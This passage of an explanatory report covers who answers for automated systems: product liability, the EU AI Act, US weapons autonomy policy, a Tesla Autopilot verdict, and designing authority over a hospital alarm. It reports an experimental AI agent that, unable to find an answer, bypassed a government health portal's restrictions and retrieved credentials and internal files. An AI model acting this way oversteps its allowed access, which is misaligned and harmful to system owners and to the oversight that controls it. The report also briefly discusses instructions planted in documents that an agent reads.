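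The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the courts have not yet had to interpret the immunity.

### Paying for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive concerns only who pays compensation. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product. The manufacturer of a defective program owes compensation for death, injury and some other kinds of damage, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how a product's ability to learn after its release affects its safety.

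A patient's family would find it hard to prove what went wrong inside a learning program. The directive therefore lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. A court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult for technical reasons. The manufacturer may then try to prove that the product was not defective.

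Suppose a patient died because the ward's alarm had learned its false rule about nurses' visits. The family would have a strong claim, since people are entitled to expect an alarm not to ignore patients because the nurses are busy. The manufacturer might argue that nobody could have known about the rule. The directive allows this kind of defence, unless a country has removed it, but only if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Engineers know about this kind of error, so the defence would probably fail. The legal gap is narrower than the one Matthias described, because a manufacturer doesn't escape liability just by being unaware of a particular rule.

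The family of the patient whose score stayed at 6 would have a weaker claim against the manufacturer, because the alarm worked as its instructions described and the committee had chosen the threshold of 7. A hospital can count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product, but changing a setting supplied for that purpose probably isn't enough. The family might have to show that the hospital was negligent under national law. If the manufacturer had supplied 7 as a default, the family could argue that the default was unsafe or that the instructions should have explained which errors it would cause. So the directive handles faulty products much better than poor choices of objective.

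### Dividing duties between maker and user

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between an AI system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a hospital, uses it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and medical devices.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six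 months, and report serious incidents.

"Competence, training and authority" resembles the HAVEit engineers' rule that authority should not exceed ability. The nurse on the ward arguably had all three but lacked time. A hospital might claim that it met its duty by appointing a qualified nurse, but a regulator could answer that a nurse with too many patients lacks the necessary support. The regulator's reading seems closer to the purpose of the law, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. Awareness of automation bias offers only modest protection, since Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed it.

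The provider states the system's intended purpose, and the deployer decides how to use the system within that purpose. Deployers take on the provider's duties if they make large changes, either by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by putting another AI system to a new, high-risk purpose. The provider must also reduce risks until those that remain are "acceptable". Deciding what is acceptable again requires weighing errors, and the provider makes that judgement first.

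An organisation that breaks these duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. The patient does not receive this money and has to seek compensation under the product directive or national law. The Act places the duty of oversight on the hospital as deployer, so it doesn't make the nurse personally liable for failing to catch an error.

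Legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The ward's original alarm might never come under them, because the Act doesn't treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. The committee that set the threshold at 7 would then have no duties under Article 26, although its choice affects patients just as much as a learned threshold would.

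### Human judgment over weapons

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve every target, because the directive permits, under certain conditions, weapons that select and attack targets without further intervention once activated.

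US diplomats explained in a 2018 paper for UN talks that what the phrase means by "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment when deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander might choose a stretch of sea containing only warships and set the weapon to search it for twenty minutes. Like Builder and colleagues' ideal commander, this commander makes the important decisions in advance.

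An area of sea that is empty of civilians may not stay empty for twenty minutes. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons addresses this by requiring weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If a weapon can't do that, it must stop the attack or seek further instructions. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

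The word "appropriate" gives officials wide discretion. Its defenders can point out that a ship's missile defences may have only seconds to fire, so the ship could be sunk if each shot required approval. Critics can reply that the officials who want a weapon also help to decide how much judgment is appropriate for it. The directive's reviews and tests make that decision less arbitrary, but the directive is internal policy, and the department can revise it without asking Congress.

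The directive creates no new crimes. Anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must follow the law of war, and a court can punish a commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but that doctrine concerns human subordinates, who can commit crimes themselves. If a weapon killed soldiers who had surrendered, as in Sparrow's example, a prosecutor would have to focus on the decision to use the weapon in that situation.

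Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one government can block the result. Its drafts have referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term preferred by supporters of meaningful human control. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for additional talks in New York. Its resolutions do not bind governments, and no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force at the end of 2026.

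### A verdict in Florida

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Autopilot required the driver to keep watching, so the driver, McGee, was in command on any ordinary reading of the rules. But in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million.

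The 33% is therefore a poor guide to what the jury wanted Tesla to pay. It is Tesla's share of the fault for the crash, and a jury can consider a driver mostly at fault while thinking the company's conduct deserves severe punishment. McGee had already settled with the family and Angulo, so they weren't asking this jury to make him pay.

A federal judge later refused to overturn the verdict, Ta Nea's *Kαμπάνα σε Tesla* (2026) reported in February. Tesla appealed. In September the victims' side argued that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reports that in November Tesla was still asking the appeals court to cancel the award and blamed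 the driver's recklessness.

A manufacturers' association supports the appeal, objecting that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). The objection would be good if McGee had known the car wouldn't stop for an obstacle and looked away anyway. It is much weaker if Tesla's marketing and design led him to think the car would stop. He could also have been both reckless and misled, which is why juries may divide fault.

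The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court either to cancel the verdict or to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that very large awards discourage useful innovation. The limit would lower the award only if it were based on Tesla's own $43 million share of the compensation. Punitive damages would then be capped at $129 million, and the total would fall to $172 million. The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million altogether, and three times that is $387 million, well above the punitive damages it awarded.

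Britain's Act wouldn't give McGee immunity for the same crash, because he had to watch the road while using Autopilot. Under the EU's new directive, if a court found the car defective, Tesla would owe the victims full compensation even though McGee was also at fault, and it could try to recover some of the money from him. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, though, so Tesla might well pay less in total than under the Florida verdict.

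The jury assigned some of the fault beyond the nearest human operator, which one would not expect from the idea of a moral crumple zone, but it still put two-thirds on him. One verdict isn't enough to establish how juries generally divide fault, and the appeal court may still change the result.

### An OpenAI agent and a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI got into non-public parts of a website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Such an agent can search websites and take other actions by itself to complete a task. No driver or pilot was present, so the case is a good test of laws that depend on identifying a person in command.

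OpenAI set the task during internal training and evaluation, when it gave an experimental model questions from a large collection and expected the model to answer them from published statistics, as IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports. The model was not for public release and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's products. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). When the model had difficulty finding the answer, it bypassed the portal's restrictions and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

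The objective was harmless, and OpenAI did not intend the means the agent used. This is close to the case of the tenant and the badly installed furnace, except that OpenAI had also built the agent. OpenAI could have started, changed or stopped the run at any time, and in that sense it was in command. But it didn't identify the intrusion until August, so nobody there used that authority to stop the agent in time.

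Emails and texts that the government later gave to parliament show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out most of these events:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal early in the morning. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident while reviewing old training and evaluation runs. |
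| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September | The agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a weakness. |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident. |
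| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it. |

OpenAI therefore knew for about four weeks before it told anyone in the Australian government, and the information it then sent was incomplete or wrong. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its public statement later that month, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

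The government had not noticed the intrusion itself. Albanese said that investigators would also ask why its systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Services Australia was responsible for the portal, an old system, and that the minister in charge wanted to move its data to a better-protected site. These weaknesses may be a reason to criticise the agency, but they don't entitle anyone to access the portal without permission.

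In OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and said it meant to "take accountability", partly by helping Australia develop ways to identify and disclose such incidents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

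Kwon told the committee that OpenAI waited to contact those affected because it wanted to understand the facts first. He accepted that waiting was a mistake and that OpenAI should have sent even partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) adds that he agreed the intrusion might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Like the ward manager who was asleep at home, he could be accountable for a run he had not started.

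OpenAI has not been charged over the Medicare breach. In November the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* claims that the agent broke no current law. No court has decided that, and Albanese didn't answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason.

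A prosecutor would still have had difficulty, because Australia's main federal offence of unauthorised access to data requires a person to have intended the access and known that it was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff apparently neither intended this access nor knew about it at the time, and a court can't convict the agent because it isn't a person. Federal law can sometimes attribute a guilty state of mind to a company whose culture tolerated lawbreaking, but proving that the company had such a culture would be much harder than showing what the agent did.

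On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies, without publishing the findings behind them. The agencies suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that does harm without having taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Since 2024, Australia has had a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone at the company wanted the harm. The offence would put the philosophers' argument about responsibility for taking a risk into law, and courts would decide which precautions were reasonable.

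To address the delay, the agencies also advised the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese went further, announcing that companies would have to report and promising a regulator that could impose significant penalties. A reporting duty suits this case better than a compensation law because the intrusion did little measurable damage and officials might otherwise never have known about it.

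The Australian government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome a duty to report, while acknowledging that they could still choose whether to do so, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

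## What should the designers of an information system decide and record?

A law can make a hospital liable for its alarm without specifying which staff may change the threshold. The people who buy, design and run the alarm have to decide that, and investigators will have trouble finding out what they decided unless they wrote it down. Management researchers have worked on methods for such decisions since the 1960s. They first asked what information managers need, and only later whom a system serves, who controls it and whom it may harm.

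### Five mistaken assumptions

In the 1960s companies began buying computers to give their managers reports on stock, sales and production. Russell Ackoff, an American who used mathematics to study how organisations work, saw many of these systems disappoint. Ackoff (1967), in *Management Misinformation Systems*, blamed five assumptions that designers seldom stated:

1. Managers suffer mainly from a lack of relevant information.
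2. They need the information they ask for.
3. Their decisions will improve once they have the information they need.
4. An organisation works better when its managers communicate more.
5. Managers need to know how to use an information system, but not how it works.

Ackoff thought managers suffered more from too much irrelevant information than from a lack of relevant information. He had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages, and he received 43 hours' worth of unsolicited reading a week. In a small experiment, writers cut eight research articles to two-thirds and one-third of their length only by deleting words, and wrote an abstract of each. Graduate students who read the one-third version did about as well on a test as those who read the full article. For the four articles that experts had rated below average, students who read only the abstract did better than the others. But only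 two students read each version of each article, and the result is better evidence about academic prose than about management.

Asking managers what information they want tends to add to the excess, because people who don't understand what they control ask for everything. At an oil company, marketing managers named almost 70 variables that might predict a new service station's sales. Researchers added about half as many again and found that about 35 were statistically significant. Another team predicted sales better with one variable, the flow of traffic. Ackoff concluded that nobody can specify what information a decision requires until they have built and tested a model that explains the decision.

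Some decisions are also too complicated for unaided judgement, even with perfect information. For these, Ackoff wanted designers to give managers a decision rule, or feedback that would let them learn from their mistakes.

Ackoff's example of harmful communication is a department store that judged one manager by total sales and another by how quickly stock turned over. The sales manager asked for as much of each item as he could possibly sell, so that he would not run out. The purchasing manager knew these requests were optimistic and bought less. When the sales manager learned this, he changed his price, and the purchasing manager reduced the order again. The store would eventually have bought and sold nothing, so it stopped the two from communicating. Ackoff admits this is a caricature, but a hospital could create the same problem. If it judged the committee by missed patients and the nurses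 by how fast they answered warnings, the committee would keep lowering the threshold and the nurses would spend less and less time on each warning.

The last assumption cost one company a lot of money. A division had spent about $2 million on computers to control its stock, and wanted to replace them with equipment costing several times as much. Ackoff plotted the stock of a few parts and found that the program was reordering them when stock was at the maximum permitted level, instead of waiting until it ran low. He estimated that the system cost almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced. The managers could have asked the same simple questions, but did not feel competent to. Ackoff thought no company should install such a system until it had trained its managers to evaluate it.

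These stories show that each assumption can fail, which is reason enough for a designer to check it. They come from a consultant and don't name the companies, so we can't tell from them how common the mistakes were.

### Who sets the objective in Ackoff's procedure?

Ackoff proposed designing the information system as part of a control system. Designers would first chart the decisions an organisation needs to make, including those that nobody is making. For example, one company decided whether to make or buy each part when it first stocked the part, and had not reviewed some of those decisions for 20 years. Designers would then model each decision to find out what information it requires, and assign decisions that require the same information to the same manager. They would decide how to collect and store data only after these steps. Finally, they would assume that the whole system had faults,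 and plan how people would detect and correct them.

He illustrated this with a company that had divided its market into about 200 areas and built a computer model of each. Every month the marketing manager and his staff entered tentative policies, and the computer forecast the results. They changed the policies until the forecasts matched "what is desired". At the end of the month the computer compared each area's actual results with the forecast. If chance couldn't explain the difference, researchers looked for the cause, and if the cause was permanent, they corrected the model.

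The procedure has no step for deciding what is desired. The marketing manager presumably chose each month's aims, within limits that his superiors had set. Since the computer compared results with the forecast, the company would get better at predicting, but an area that performed exactly as forecast would prompt no questions, even if its target was foolish. Ackoff expected the chart of decisions to expose bad measures of performance, such as those at the department store, but someone with authority over both departments would still have to replace those measures.

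On the ward, his procedure would help separate changes that need a new objective from those that don't. Suppose the committee records that a miss is as bad as five needless warnings. The threshold formula then implies that the program should warn at 5 when 20% of patients are deteriorating, and at 7 when only 5% are. A statistician could make that change without consulting anyone about values, because the ratio is the same. If the committee later decided that a miss was as bad as ten needless warnings, the threshold for a ward with 5% deteriorating would drop from 7 to 6, and the committee would be responsible for that change. A hospital that records only the threshold can't tell which kind of change it is making.

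### Naming the owner

Peter Checkland and his colleagues began developing soft systems methodology in 1969, after engineers' methods had failed in companies whose managers disagreed about what the problem was. Checkland (2000), in *Soft Systems Methodology*, looks back on 30 years of using it. People who follow the method start by writing a short description, called a root definition, of an activity that somebody might consider worthwhile. They then model that activity, rather than how the organisation works, and use the model to argue about what the organisation does.

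A root definition centres on a transformation, in which something goes in and comes out changed. Checkland warns against the common error of transforming a "need for food" into "food", which would make a caterer's fortune. Vanguard Method's *Peter Checkland* lists this and five other elements, whose initials spell CATWOE. A doctor and a finance director might fill them in differently for the same alarm:

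| Element | A doctor's definition | A finance director's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, who benefit | Patients | The hospital's funders |
| Actors, who carry out the activity | The nurses, with the program's help | A smaller night staff, with the program's help |
| Transformation | Deteriorating patients nobody has noticed become patients a nurse has examined | Patients whom nurses check every hour become patients whom a program checks |
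| Worldview, which makes the activity meaningful | Early treatment saves lives | Nurses shouldn't spend time on what a machine can do |
| Owner, who could stop the activity | The medical director | The hospital board |
| Environment, which people take as given | The number of night nurses | The annual budget |

The doctor assumes the number of nurses is fixed, while the finance director hopes to reduce it. Both could vote to buy the alarm and not notice that they disagreed until the board cut a nursing post.

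For Checkland, the "owner" is someone who could decide to stop the system, whether or not they own the equipment. He also asks users to define how they will judge performance, because he thinks no monitoring is completely neutral. They check whether the activity produces its output, uses as few resources as possible, and serves a longer-term aim. To define the last of these criteria, they have to consider what the owner wants. For example, an alarm might alert nurses to nearly every deteriorating patient but still be pointless if doctors always arrived too late.

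Checkland advises modelling some activities that cut across departments. At a petrochemical company, no single department was responsible for innovation, and a model of it revealed activities that nobody was carrying out. Similarly, getting help to a patient at night involves the ward, the doctors' rota and whoever maintains the sensors, so a study of the alarm alone might miss the cause of a delay.

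However, the owner in a root definition is only notional. Writing "medical director" in the table doesn't give her the power to switch anything off. The manager who commissions the study may not have that power either, so IfM's *Soft Systems Methodology* lists the client, who caused the study to take place, separately from the problem's owners.

Checkland includes an analysis of power, in which people discuss what someone needs to get things done in their organisation, such as knowledge, a particular post, charisma or impudence. He warns that this takes tact, because people in many organisations aren't confident enough to discuss power openly. In those organisations, the definition will probably name whoever already has the most power.

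### Asking who ought to decide

Critical systems heuristics, which Werner Ulrich published in 1983, makes the right to decide a question in its own right. He drew up twelve questions about what he calls boundary judgements, meaning people's assumptions about what belongs to a system and what they may leave out. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, arrange them in four groups, which come to this in plainer words:

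| Group | People | Their concern | What is hard to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? | What is the purpose? | What counts as success? |
| Control | Who decides? | What does the decision-maker control? | What lies outside the decision-maker's control? |
| Knowledge | Who provides expertise? | What knowledge and skills are relevant? | What do people rely on as a guarantee that it will work? |
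| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people the system harms but doesn't involve? | What chance do those people have to express their interests and free themselves from the system's worldview? | Where can people with different worldviews reconcile them? |

Users answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. On the ward, the committee ought to decide, but an engineer who typed in a default may be deciding instead. Critics can also use the questions to challenge a plan. td-net's *Emancipatory boundary critique* gives Ulrich's example of a new farming method, where someone asks which people in the region have the means and skills to adopt it and whether the plan will serve only them.

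Two of the questions cover problems CATWOE doesn't raise directly. Ulrich and Reynolds want some things to stay outside the decision-maker's control, so that others can hold the decision-maker to account. If the hospital's committee also kept the only record of missed patients, nobody else could check its choices. Ulrich and Reynolds also warn against false guarantees, such as an expert's unjustified certainty. The alarm's 89% accuracy would be a false guarantee if people took it to mean that the alarm rarely missed anyone.

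Martin Reynolds used the questions in the 1990s to evaluate three projects in Botswana that were supposed to involve rural people in planning the use of land and wildlife. In his ideal, the people who shared the land made the decisions, with advice from experts independent of them. In the actual projects, the government and foreign donors supplied much of the money, and private consultants and other organisations supplied much of the expertise. Reynolds based his ideal mainly on his own preparatory reading, so someone else might have chosen a different one. He and Ulrich accept this, arguing that every evaluation starts from assumptions about what ought to happen and that evaluators should state theirs.

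Software engineers can ask the same questions when they work out what a program should do. Becker's *Critical Systems Thinking and Design* describes combining these questions with a standard method for specifying software to expose assumptions that usually stay hidden, such as whose knowledge counts.

Ulrich and Reynolds insist that the questions should expose boundary judgements and keep them open to challenge, and that treating the answers as final misuses the method. A hospital still has to decide who may switch off the alarm on a given night, but it could keep its answers open to challenge by giving each one a review date and recording who disagreed.

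### Does naming people give them any power?

A patients' representative could ask the committee all twelve questions and still lose every vote. Gerald Midgley, another systems researcher, argued more generally that the method depends on debate, so it fails when powerful people refuse to take part. He thought researchers who wanted to free people from coercion would also need to campaign and take political action.

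Ulrich (2001), in *Critically Systemic Discourse*, claims that people can use his approach without any particular expertise or institution. This gives a patient some standing to challenge an expert, because technical knowledge can't prove whose interests a system ought to serve. *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (i2Insights, 2022) says that choosing between boundary judgements is a question of legitimacy rather than validity, and that democratic processes can work meaningfully once people can see what each claim leaves out.

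This reply holds where such processes exist. In a democracy, a hospital's board, its regulator, the courts and newspapers can all use information that the committee would have preferred to ignore. People subject to an army or a secretive company may have nowhere to take what they learn.

In *Critical Systems Heuristics*, Hutcheson, Morton and Blair (2023) reviewed 77 papers on the method and think that exposing how power works is a first step towards changing it. One of the papers modestly supports this view. Luckett applied the method's questions to rules on quality in South African universities. Her findings influenced the final policy, but she was cautious about how far the method had dealt with power and control.

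The people who ask the questions have power too, because they choose whom to invite and how to record the answers. Córdoba and Midgley (2003), in *Addressing organisational and societal concerns*, used critical systems thinking to plan information systems in Colombia. The project raised an issue about the practitioner's ethics, which they later examined using Michel Foucault's ideas on power and ethics.

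Midgley is right that a name on a chart confers no power, but a designer can attach rights to the name. The hospital could let the patients' representative see the alarm's records, require the committee to reconsider the ratio within a month, and take a disagreement to the board. If a committee refused any of these rights, it would at least have to put the refusal in writing.

### What must the system report?

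A record of who decides is of little use if the decision-maker never learns that a decision was wrong. Builder and colleagues, whose theory is that a commander's plan should determine which messages matter, divide the work between the commander and the information system. The system must:

- give commanders the information they need to form and refine a plan;
- pass the plan down accurately;
- report quickly and clearly up the chain when the plan has failed or is about to.

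The commander is responsible for the quality of the ideas, expressing them, and being receptive to information that refutes them. A general therefore can't blame slow radios for a bad plan, and a supplier can't claim that faster radios would fix it.

Designers can use the duty to report failure to rank messages. News that refutes the plan must reach the commander even if he would rather hear that all is well. Ackoff's market system similarly singled out areas that departed from the forecast. Both methods depend on someone having recorded what they expected, because a program can't report the failure of an assumption nobody gave it.

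On the ward, the committee would assume that the sensors work, that a nurse responds to each warning within, say, ten minutes, and that the alarm misses no more patients than its threshold implies. The first two assumptions can fail within minutes, so someone on duty needs to know immediately when they do. For example, if a nurse is busy with an emergency and doesn't answer a warning, the program should pass it to the senior nurse.

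The number of missed patients takes longer to judge. With a threshold of 5, the calculation for the ward predicts that the alarm will miss 13.5% of deteriorating patients, or about seven in a month when 50 deteriorate. Chance alone would raise the number to 12 or more in only about 3% of such months, so 12 would be a reasonable number at which to start an inquiry. A lower trigger would detect a faulty alarm sooner but cause more needless inquiries, so the designers have to weigh these two errors when they choose it.

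Builder and colleagues can hold the commander responsible for being receptive, but no information system can ensure that the commander is. Planners discounted warnings before Arnhem, and a committee can ignore a monthly figure. The hospital could reduce that risk by also sending the report to a safety officer who had no part in choosing the threshold.

Nurses also need enough information to dispute the program's warnings. Ulrich discusses Nissen, who objected in 1989 to replacing information systems entirely with automatic data processing, because people would then be unable to check claims before acting on them. A warning that shows the patient's readings and when they were taken lets a nurse notice that a pulse of zero comes from a loose sensor. Designers should include only the details that help with such checks, because more would overload nurses with information, as in Ackoff's 600-page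 report.

### Whose instructions should a software agent follow?

Recording who may decide what is harder when the system takes instructions in ordinary language. Suppose the hospital replaced its alarm program with an agent built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) and let it read patients' records and message doctors. The company that trained the model would have given it rules, the hospital's software team would write standing instructions, and nurses would type requests. The records might include letters from outside the hospital that also contain instructions.

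OpenAI ranks these sources in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In the version published in late 2025, OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products with the model, then instructions from users. Defaults that developers and users may change rank below all three. Instructions in a document or web page that the model reads have no authority by default, so the agent should not stop sending warnings just because a letter in a patient's file says to.

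Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to "operators" who build products, then to users. The order is looser than OpenAI's. Operators may restrict what users can do, but they can't turn Claude against users' basic interests. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse seriously unethical requests, even from Anthropic.

Both documents rank kinds of people, but neither can determine which hospital employee may write the standing instructions. If a technician types them, the agent ranks that technician above every nurse on the ward. Each company also ranks its own rules highest, which helps prevent misuse but means that a hospital accepts some objectives it had no part in choosing.

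Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, propose that research teams with AI agents assign authority action by action. They separate permission to propose, recommend, carry out, approve, redirect, stop, reassign or escalate a piece of work. A role label such as "critic" doesn't settle these permissions, because a critic may find a serious fault without being allowed to stop the work. They treat changing the authorisation rules as another action that needs an owner, which is the change authority described earlier. Routine, reversible actions can be delegated widely, but costly or irreversible ones may need stronger approval.

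Zheng and colleagues also distinguish formal authority from influence. An agent that chooses which options a doctor sees can shape the decision without having the right to make it. They consider human approval real only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and reject the recommendation or refer it to someone else. If a nurse has ten seconds to approve a drug order, the approval probably doesn't meet these conditions. The framework is a way to describe and compare arrangements, and they present no experiment showing that it improves them.

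Another 2026 proposal, *Intelligent AI Delegation* by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, deals with agents that pass work to other agents. It treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as tasks, with clear roles and limits. This approach would help an investigator trace a mistaken drug order through four programs. Each program would still need a person or organisation to answer for harm.

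An agent may not comply with a written limit. A hospital that doesn't want its agent to order drugs should therefore tell it not to and also withhold the credentials that the pharmacy's system requires. Technical barriers can fail too, as the Medicare portal's did, so somebody also has to read the logs soon enough to stop the agent.

### A record for the hospital alarm

The following table applies these methods to the ward's original alarm. It is this report's own example, and no law or published standard prescribes it. It assumes a hospital with a medical director, a statistician, and a safety officer who reports directly to the board.

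| Decision | Who | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set the error costs | A committee of doctors, nurses, managers and patients' representatives agrees how many needless warnings are as bad as one miss. If it can't agree, the medical director decides. | This is a judgement of value. Patients bear the misses and nurses bear the needless warnings, so both need a voice, and someone has to be able to end the argument. |
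| Change the threshold | The statistician recalculates it when the mix of patients changes, and the medical director approves the new number. | The calculation needs statistical skill but no new objective. A second person may catch a mistake before it affects patients. |
| Override the alarm | The nurse looking after the patient may call a doctor without a warning, or delay her response to one and note why. | She can examine the patient and knows what else is happening on the ward. |
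| Stop the alarm | The senior nurse on duty may switch it off if she orders checks by hand. | She is present at night and knows whether her staff can do the checks. A committee would take too long. |
| See the logs | Nurses see their own patients' logs. The committee, including the patients' representatives, sees totals without names. The safety officer sees everything. | Nurses need to check warnings, and the committee needs to see the results of its ratio. The officer can investigate without depending on the people who chose it. |
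| Answer for harm | The medical director explains the ratio and the threshold. The nurses explain their own decisions, given the time and information they had. The hospital or manufacturer pays any compensation the law requires. | People should answer for what they had the authority and ability to decide. An organisation can pay for losses that no nurse could afford. |

Some of these entries are open to challenge. The medical director both settles disputes about the ratio and approves the threshold, which is a lot of power for one person. The board could settle the disputes instead, but its members may know less about what a miss does to a patient. A nurse in an emergency has no time to write down why she delayed a response, so she should be able to record the reason at the end of her shift.

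The hospital should date every entry and name the person who must renew it. Otherwise a ratio may stay in force for years after the committee that set it dissolves, as happened with the 7. If a review date passes, the alarm should keep running, because patients still need it, but the board should get a weekly reminder until somebody reconsiders the ratio.
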